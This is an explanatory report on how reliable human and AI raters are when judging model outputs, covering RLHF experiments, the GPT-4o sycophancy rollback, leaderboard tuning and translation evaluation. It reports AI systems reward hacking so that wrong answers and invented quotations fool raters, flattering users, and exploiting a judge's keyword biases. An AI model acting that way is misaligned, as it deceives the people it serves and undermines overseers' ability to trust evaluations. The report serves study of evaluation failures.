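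In *FinResearchBench II*, a panel of three AI judges agreed with the majority of human analysts on 90.4% of items. Agreement was 98.7% on items where both the analysts and the AI panel were unanimous. The AI judges disagreed among themselves on 616 items, and the analysts were also divided on 60% of those. A split among AI judges can therefore help a developer decide which items need more human raters.

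## What happens when models are trained on the ratings?

Researchers usually measure raters' reliability on outputs that were not optimized for approval. A model trained on ratings, or on the scores of a reward model trained to predict them, produces more of whatever raters approve, including the kinds of error they tend to miss. Raters can therefore approve a much larger share of the wrong outputs than before training, even if they judge each kind of output exactly as before.

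Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly and never finds the answer to the other half. Raters accept 90% of its correct answers. Nine in ten of its wrong answers are clumsy, and raters accept 10% of those. The rest are convincing, and raters accept 90% of them. The false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept, is then 18%.

Now a developer trains the model, using the chance that raters will accept an answer as the reward. If the training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, its ideal result has a known form. The trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

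π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the training go further.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers that are convincing | False approval rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 18% | 54% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 38% | 64% |
| After training, β = 0.2 | 50% | 86% | 79% | 84% |

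The model's approval rate has risen by 30 points, even though it has learned nothing about the questions it couldn't answer. Correcting for the raters' errors would not help if the developer had measured them before training, because the approval equation would give an accuracy of 92% with the old false approval rate of 18%.

The formula predicts the most damage on questions that the model can never answer correctly. On questions it can sometimes answer correctly, training leaves the ratio of correct answers to convincing wrong ones unchanged if raters accept both equally often. A model that is mostly right on those questions therefore stays mostly right.

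### An experiment with human raters

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF leads to reward hacking that also fools people. They trained two small models, each with 7 billion parameters, and had raters judge outputs from before and after training.

One model, based on Llama 2, answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was correct. The other model, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

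For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

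Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading questions and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless in a trial round. The 35 remaining reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per item. The 10 remaining programming raters were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per item and could run each program on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts and did not tell them which model had produced an output. Raters judged both versions on 250 questions per task.

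| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong on 58.5% of outputs, which is worse than chance. They also seem to have rejected more of the correct answers. About half of the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false approval rate should have raised the overall approval rate by about 12 points, but it rose by only 6.

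Lack of effort does not explain the errors. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people do not account for the result either.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

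### What the convincing errors looked like

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but raters found the trained version's more convincing. The untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one item about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed with it because of the "statement and statistics". The trained model also argued more consistently than the untrained one, which sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, revealing the error.

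The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the rater recognized only the untrained model's program as wrong. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters found them hard to read and relied on their own tests instead.

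These errors were also hard to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to recognise wrong programs. It did little better than guessing, although similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Does the result hold up?

The raters had about three minutes, but a passage of 3,700 words takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the raters' skill, and that more skilled or less skilled raters might have given different results.

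A more serious objection is that the models were trained without access to the full passages. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, so the reading model received only the opening. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could not check an argument against it.

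Fluri and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as before, and the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full text, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original fall in accuracy therefore depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

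Their rerun included no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would have found the corrected model's errors less convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model. The training code for that model had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design, since people with little time cannot check a long article either. This is a fair defence of the reward model, which resembles a rater who hasn't read the passage, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained hadn't read it either. That model seldom had the information to find the correct answer, and in the worked example above, training on fallible ratings does most harm when the model lacks that information.

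The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on ratings can make errors more convincing, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so. A model that outperforms its raters may behave more like the corrected version on questions it can answer, and more like the original on questions that are too hard for both it and the raters.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but on a test of political neutrality, it also increased weasel words by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

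### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fluri and colleagues accept that optimising models for user feedback has led them to mislead people in practice. OpenAI had a related problem when it used such feedback in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

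Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

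Before the launch, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like it. The company's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, and launched the model.

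The users may have been right about what they liked, but a user can rate a supportive reply before learning whether its advice was any good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The trial was also a poor check on the training, because both relied partly on the same kind of rating. If thumbs-up ratings reward flattery during training, a trial that counts them will probably reward it again, however many new users take part. The expert testers had a chance of noticing the problem because they judged instead whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

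OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good. Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

### Tuning models for a leaderboard

Developers can also optimise for ratings without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the one that people like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers do this with private models, whose scores they did not have to publish. The researchers identified 27 private models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the first three months of the year. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models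 on the leaderboard.

When a developer submits several versions of a model and picks the highest score, that score is partly luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

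LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. A lead of 11 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.6%. LMArena also points out that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals, and says that any developer could test as many versions as it had room for. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

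New votes remove luck but not a real preference for the wrong qualities. If one of the 27 versions wins because voters like its tone, it will keep winning with new voters. LMArena considers it good that testing helps developers find their best models, which it does to the extent that voters can recognise them. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The entry had reached second place, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, but users found the model less impressive than its rank suggested. LMArena added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

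Singh and colleagues also measured how much developers could gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with a different share of Arena data each time. They compared the results with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
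|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The tuned models' win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, did not improve. LMArena objects that an AI judge decided the ArenaHard comparisons, so the results don't show that human voters would have preferred the tuned models. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes. But that correlation was measured on existing models, and it might be weaker for models tuned on this kind of data. Part of the gain may also be a real improvement on the kinds of requests Arena users make, which MMLU would not measure.

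### Does AI feedback avoid the problem?

An AI judge does not get tired and can check far more outputs than people can, but it may also reward plausibility if it has nothing to compare an answer against. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts. The model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. It had to answer without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

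The wrong answers also became more convincing to models not used in the training. A Llama judge's false approval rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Zhou then trained the model to satisfy three judges from different families at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge not used in the training rose from 56% to 85%. Requiring several judges to agree did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to miss the same errors.

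A more capable judge helps only to a degree. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models in 12 pairings with AI judges, most of which were larger than the model they judged. The judges accepted a larger share of answers as training went on in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. Late in training, the best judge accepted 47–54% of wrong answers and the others accepted 76–99%. The best judge accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

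Wang also trained both models on the true answers. The larger model gained 5.4 points in accuracy, so the judge's errors had been limiting its improvement. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with this perfect reward, so the judges' errors cannot explain its flat accuracy.

Zhou found that having the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's cut its false approval rate from 72% to 1%, which was much more effective than asking it to check carefully. The judge could already solve the problems, but seeing a proposed answer had anchored it, much as a confident opening can anchor a human rater. However, the method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that it can match exactly, so it is least useful when the model outperforms its judge. On programming tasks, it made the smallest judge less reliable, because that judge's own solutions were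 mostly wrong.

Another approach is to have a second model argue against the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that this kept the judge accurate during training and kept the model's accuracy from falling later.

These experiments used small models on tasks that current models do well. Zhou points out that the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the same model could reason at length and got 84% of problems right, the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points. For current models, a large gap would be possible only on tasks they still often get wrong, which are also likely to be hard for people to check.

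AI judges have weaknesses too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that exploited the weight a judge gave to certain keywords by starting every explanation with boilerplate full of them. A human rater would probably notice that trick. People are less likely to notice errors that exploit a bias they share with the judge, such as a preference for convincing or agreeable text. A judge trained on human preferences may have learned that bias from raters. If so, a final human comparison could favour a model trained on AI feedback partly because of errors it learned in training. Neither Zhou nor Wang reports showing the wrong answers to human raters, so their experiments don't reveal how many of those errors would also fool people.

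## What happened when translation systems overtook crowd raters?

Machine translation has the longest record of model outputs becoming too good for ordinary raters to judge. By 2018, crowd workers could no longer reliably tell the best systems' news translations from a professional's, though professional translators still could. Researchers have argued since then about whose ratings to trust and how to collect them.

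### Microsoft's parity claim

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system translated news as well as professionals did. They considered a system to have reached parity if there was no statistically significant difference between people's scores for its translations and their scores for human translations of the same texts.

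Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers. The system's scores met the definition of parity with professionals and were significantly higher than those for translations by non-professional crowd workers. Crowd workers were therefore judging whether the system matched professionals, even though it translated better than other crowd workers.

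Under this definition, a weaker evaluation makes parity easier to reach. Suppose the human translations are 3 points better, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 500 scores for each side, the gap falls just short of significance, so the system counts as at parity. With 2,000 scores each, the same gap is clearly significant. Raters who overlook errors also help the system, because they shrink the measured gap. A sounder test would set in advance the largest gap that doesn't matter, then show that the true gap is smaller.

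Hassan and colleagues qualified their claim of parity, writing that the system would still make mistakes and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

### Professionals, whole documents and original texts

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, re-evaluated the translations Microsoft had released. They suspected that the choice of texts had favoured the machine. About half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences came from English news that a person had translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and these sentences did have a less varied vocabulary than those first written in Chinese.

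Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked three English versions of each sentence: Microsoft's human translation, Microsoft's system output, and Google Translate's output. They worked through 49 news documents in order, with the previous and next sentences in view. For texts first written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's system. For texts first written in English, Microsoft's system ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

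Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's crowd ratings. When they kept only the texts first written in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher in these ratings too. So even the crowd workers had noticed a difference, but including the easier texts had obscured it.

The gap was wider when professionals did the rating. On the original Chinese texts, they rated the human translation 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's system on the study's scale. The researchers rated it 0.38 points higher, which was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130, although both figures are low. There were only two professionals, so this is weak evidence about expertise. One of them was a native English speaker and the researchers were all native Chinese speakers, so first language may explain some of the difference.

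Everyone in this study saw the neighbouring sentences, so its results could not show how much context matters. Läubli and colleagues tested that in 2018 on the same Microsoft data. Their raters preferred the human translation more strongly when judging whole documents than when judging isolated sentences. Microsoft's system translated each sentence on its own, so it might, for example, give a company two different names in one article, which a rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice.

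### Marking errors instead of giving scores

In the largest re-evaluation, *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) hired professional translators to re-rate translations from the 2020 competition run by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The translators highlighted each error in a segment (typically a sentence), chose its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and labelled it major, minor or neutral, rather than giving an overall score. This scheme is a version of an older framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

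A major error adds 5 points to a segment's penalty, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. Neutral marks, for matters of pure taste, add nothing. A segment with a mistranslated phrase, an awkward expression and a misplaced comma would typically score 5 + 1 + 0.1, or 6.1. Raters could mark at most five errors per segment, and a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25, so 25 is the worst possible score.

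Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell systems apart. This is a statistical reason, so the weight does not mean that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one.

Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them rated each segment. They saw whole documents and did not know which translations came from people. For comparison, six other professionals and a group of crowd workers scored the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows the two human translations from Chinese to English and three of the eight machine systems.

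| Translation | WMT's crowd (rank of 9) | Crowd, 0–6 scale (rank of 10) | Professionals, 0–6 scale (rank of 10) | Professionals, error penalty (rank of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not scored | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 9th | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| DiDi_NLP | 2nd | 4.91 (9th) | 3.95 (9th) | 5.48 (9th) |
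| Online-B | 5th | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

WMT's crowd workers scored only one of the two human translations and ranked it last of nine. The professionals who marked errors ranked the same translation second of ten, behind the other human translation.

This reversal makes the crowd look worse than it was, because WMT's workers never saw the Chinese text. They compared each output with a human translation, so a correct translation in different words could lose marks. But the crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale did see the Chinese text, and they still ranked the same human translation seventh. Their average scores for the ten translations ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11. Professionals using the same scale ranked the two human translations highest. The improvement therefore seems to have come mostly from using professional raters, though each segment also had three professional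 ratings and only one from the crowd.

In English to German, the crowd did better, ranking the two standard human translations first and second, as the professionals did. A third human translation, which linguists had reworded as much as possible, ranked third with the professionals but last of ten in WMT's own evaluation. Freitag and colleagues attribute its low rank to a crowd preference for literal translations that are easy to check. But WMT's raters for German were researchers and translators, so this preference is apparently not limited to crowd workers.

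The professionals also varied in strictness. In Chinese to English, the most lenient gave an average penalty of 3.5 and the strictest 6.3, a larger gap than between the best human translation and the worst machine system. Freitag and colleagues had each rater judge all ten translations of a document to keep these differences from distorting the ranking. They estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

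### Can automatic metrics do better than people?

Translation researchers also score translations with programs called automatic metrics, which often compare them with a human translation. Freitag and colleagues found that almost all the metrics they tested matched the professionals' ranking of machine systems better than WMT's human ratings did. Their average rank correlation with the professionals' ranking was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for Chinese, where 1 means the same order. When the researchers added the human translations to the ranking, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16. The metrics ranked the machine systems fairly well but mostly failed to show that the human translations were better.

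Metrics have since improved, and many researchers now rely on them alone. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from major 2025 conferences and found that 55 included no human evaluation.

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) evaluated human raters by the same standard as automatic metrics. They collected translations that several groups of people had rated, and used one group's MQM marks as the reference labels. They measured how well each other group and each metric reproduced that group's ranking of the translation systems. No rater could belong to two groups, because raters tend to agree with their own judgments.

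| Test set | Best human group | Best metric |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 96.5% | 86.8% |
| English to German, 2022 | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| English to German, 2023 | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 80.1% | 86.1% |

People were clearly ahead of metrics only in 2020. Proietti and colleagues excluded any metric that had trained on a test set, which may have kept newer metrics out of that comparison. The 2022 and 2023 differences were not significant, and in 2024 the only human group used a simpler method than MQM. Metrics often beat people by a wider margin at ranking translations of a single sentence or paragraph, but that measure favours continuous scores over the whole-number penalties people tend to produce.

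Proietti and colleagues do not conclude that metrics have reached human parity. Some of the human ratings may have been poor. In the 2023 German set, which had only 145 segments, most human groups did no better than BLEU, an old metric that counts matching words. The translations may also have been too easy to be a real test, since a metric that assesses only fluency matched one of the human groups. And a metric may outrank a person only because it better matches the habits of the people who wrote the reference labels. One team got exceptionally high agreement by fitting its metric to those raters.

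WMT's 2026 evaluation exposed a cruder weakness in automatic metrics. Ten of its language pairs had no human translation to serve as a reference, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitutes by generating translations with seven models and using metrics to choose the best. In their first version, the metrics chose a text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Anyone who could read the target language would have rejected them at once, even without knowing anything about translation. Adding an automatic language check solved the problem.

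Kanojia and colleagues also tested the metrics on the translations that people had rated highest the year before. The best metric's scores correlated at only 0.50 with the human scores, and the other two at 0.17 and 0.07. A metric can therefore be good at separating usable translations from broken ones but poor at picking the best of the good ones. When WMT's raters later scored the finished references, some were about as good as the strongest systems, but others were up to 17 points worse on a 100-point scale. A metric that compares outputs with one of the weaker references could penalise a system for translating better than the reference.

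### What slower raters found in newer systems

The quality of human ratings has also remained a problem. WMT now mostly uses error span annotation, in which raters mark major and minor errors without naming their type and then give a score from 0 to 100. In WMT's 2024 ratings of English to Russian, the median rater spent 34 seconds on each segment.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators, working without time pressure, judge a sample of the same translations. The sample covered the human reference and the seven top-rated systems. The professionals used a new scheme called RATE, which has five severity levels and scores accuracy and fluency separately. A second group, who needed certified English but not translation experience, used WMT's method.

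| | WMT's raters | Second group, WMT's method | Professionals, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups of systems with distinguishable scores | 2 | 6 | 7 |

WMT's raters could separate only one of the eight translations from the rest. The second group used nearly the same method and found five times as many errors, so the choice of raters and the time they take may matter more than the method. But Popov and colleagues did not have one group try every method, so they cannot separate the effects of skill, time and instructions. Some of the extra errors the second group marked may also be matters of taste.

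In the earlier studies, more careful rating had put people back in front. Here, the professionals gave two machine systems higher scores for accuracy than the human translation:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Human reference | 80.8 | 87.1 |

The human translation was the most fluent of the eight, but Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken people in accuracy. This reverses the usual worry that machines write smoothly and get the facts wrong. The conclusion is based on one language pair and one set of human translations, which may not represent the best professional work. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose own system came sixth for accuracy and third for fluency. The systems date from 2024, and current models are presumably more accurate.

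In the 2026 evaluation, raters scored competing translations side by side (WMT, 2026). Some human entries were fresh translations, and others were machine drafts corrected by a person. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an AI judge gave the corrected drafts an average rank of 1.3 and the fresh human translations 13.3. The correction may have produced a more polished text, but the judge may also have favoured wording close to the source, much as WMT's raters seem to have done with the reworded German translation. The ranking does not show which explanation is right.

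### A second pass over the same translation

Even trained professionals miss errors on a first reading. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how much professionals' error marks overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both marked the same places. Two professionals scored 0.51 on average, even though a one-character overlap counted as a match. They scored 0.33 on minor errors. The best of four AI models scored 0.44 with the professionals overall and 0.17 on minor errors, though none of the four was a leading model by then. Minor errors matter more as systems improve, because the best systems make few major errors.

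Alon Lavie, who works on WMT's evaluation of metrics, told Slator that human evaluators miss different subsets of errors. If so, a second reading should catch some of the errors missed in the first. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested this at Google with 18 professional translators in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). Each translator received a translation with errors already marked and could delete, change or add marks. The original marks came from the same translator's earlier work, a colleague or an automatic system, and the translators did not know which. The table shows percentages of the original marks, with Chinese to English first and English to German second.

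| Source of the original marks | Deleted or changed | Newly added |
|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 19% and 17% | 30% and 41% |
| A colleague | 38% and 33% | 59% and 55% |
| An automatic system | 52% and 53% | 174% and 202% |

Translators who reviewed their own work kept more than 80% of their marks unchanged and added at least 30% more, so in the second pass they mostly found errors they had missed in the first. The second pass also made separate groups of translators agree more often on which of two translations was better. Agreement rose from about 57% to 65% in German and from 53% to 57% in Chinese. Higher agreement doesn't prove higher accuracy, but the groups shared no members and had not seen each other's marks.

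A reviewer might also accept a colleague's mistakes. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false error marks to one document in each language pair. Each mark labelled one or two words as a major error, though none of the three original translators had found any fault there.

Reviewers kept 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. A few reviewers account for much of this. The median reviewer kept 8.8% and 13.5% respectively, while one German reviewer kept 78.8%. Some false marks may have matched real errors that all three translators had missed, but that can't have happened often because the words and error types were chosen at random. A second pass is therefore a fairly safe way to find more errors, as long as someone checks for reviewers who accept marks uncritically.

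### What carries over to other tasks

The mistake in the 2018 parity claim could occur in any human evaluation that finds no significant difference, including the comparison of AI and human feedback by Lee and colleagues. The translation studies suggest ways to check whether two models really are equally good, such as repeating the comparison with harder inputs. A developer comparing two coding models could also show raters whole programs instead of single functions, since some bugs appear only when functions interact.

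Extra time may help raters less on some other tasks. A translator who doubts a phrase can check it against the source, which contains most of what they need to judge it. That is probably one reason slower raters found so many more errors. Raters can also check summaries and answers about a supplied document against the text, but an expert who spends six more hours on a research plan may still not know whether the experiment would work.

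The penalty scheme also suits translation unusually well. One mistranslated sentence usually leaves the rest of an article usable, so it makes sense to add up errors. In a mathematical proof, a single invalid step can make everything after it worthless, so a fixed weight of 5 would make no sense. Asking raters to point to each error is still useful for a proof, because others can then check the objection.

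In the early disputes, researchers could appeal to professional translators over the crowd because the professionals were still better than the machines in 2018 and 2021. That may not be possible for other tasks. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) observes that judging an excellent translation can take as much skill as producing one. The benchmark is designed to make judging easier than translating. Contributors have submitted 3,456 difficult inputs in 109 languages, each with a correct translation and at least one rule describing a specific mistake to look for.

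One input is an English sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. A rater who missed the clue might accept that translation, and so might an AI judge. Once someone writes a rule that the nurses must be male, anyone who reads Czech can check the word. The method works for other tasks too if someone knows which mistake to look for, but it catches only the mistakes that the rule's author had in mind. Zouhar and colleagues therefore do not present the benchmark as a measure of typical translation quality.

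## How far does replacing crowd workers with experts help?

Professional translators found many errors that crowd workers had missed. Developers also hire lawyers, nurses, engineers and physicists to judge models, to catch the kinds of errors that crowd workers miss. But presentation sways experts too, and the test questions and answer keys they write contain mistakes.

### Comparing models with professionals

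*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test built around paid professional work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These occupations pay the most in total wages and mainly involve computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. OpenAI released 220 tasks publicly.

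For each of those 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation read the request, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained their ranking. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025. Its work won or tied against the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

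Much of Claude's lead came from appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when researchers prompted it to check its work, mostly for layout faults. Clients care about layout, but an expert's overall preference, like a crowd worker's, combines layout with correctness.

The experts could also sometimes guess who had produced the work. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left style and content alone, because changing them would have changed what the experts were judging. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognized a model's work could have marked it down out of dislike for AI or up out of admiration for that model, and the study does not measure either effect.

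A win rate also counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one as the same loss. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to re-examine a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing outputs as bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ones, which included errors such as a wrong diagnosis, made up about 3% of the losing outputs. The experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in another 23% of cases. Most of the remaining outputs were usable but weaker than the professional's.

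### How much room do the scores have left?

Models have improved quickly on this test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports a score of 84.9% for that model, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether experts or an AI judge made these comparisons. The score also counts ties as successes, so an evenly matched model can score above 50%. It would score 60%, for example, if a fifth of the comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest.

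Disagreement among experts limits how high a model can score. In the original study, two experts who graded the same output agreed 71% of the time. If there were no ties and each expert independently picked the better work with probability q, two experts would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 71% would then mean that q is about 82%, so a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons.

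This calculation is too simple to give an exact ceiling. Ties raise the score, and experts would probably agree more often if one side's work were far better. Still, once a model scores 85%, the test may not be able to measure much further progress. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with a strong model's work once models outperform professionals, but the score would then no longer show how a model compares with a professional.

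Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results only from GDPval-AA, a version of the test that ranks models by Elo score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748, Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol should beat GPT-5.5 in about 81% of comparisons. Neither the Elo scores nor this win rate measures how often a professional would have done the job better.

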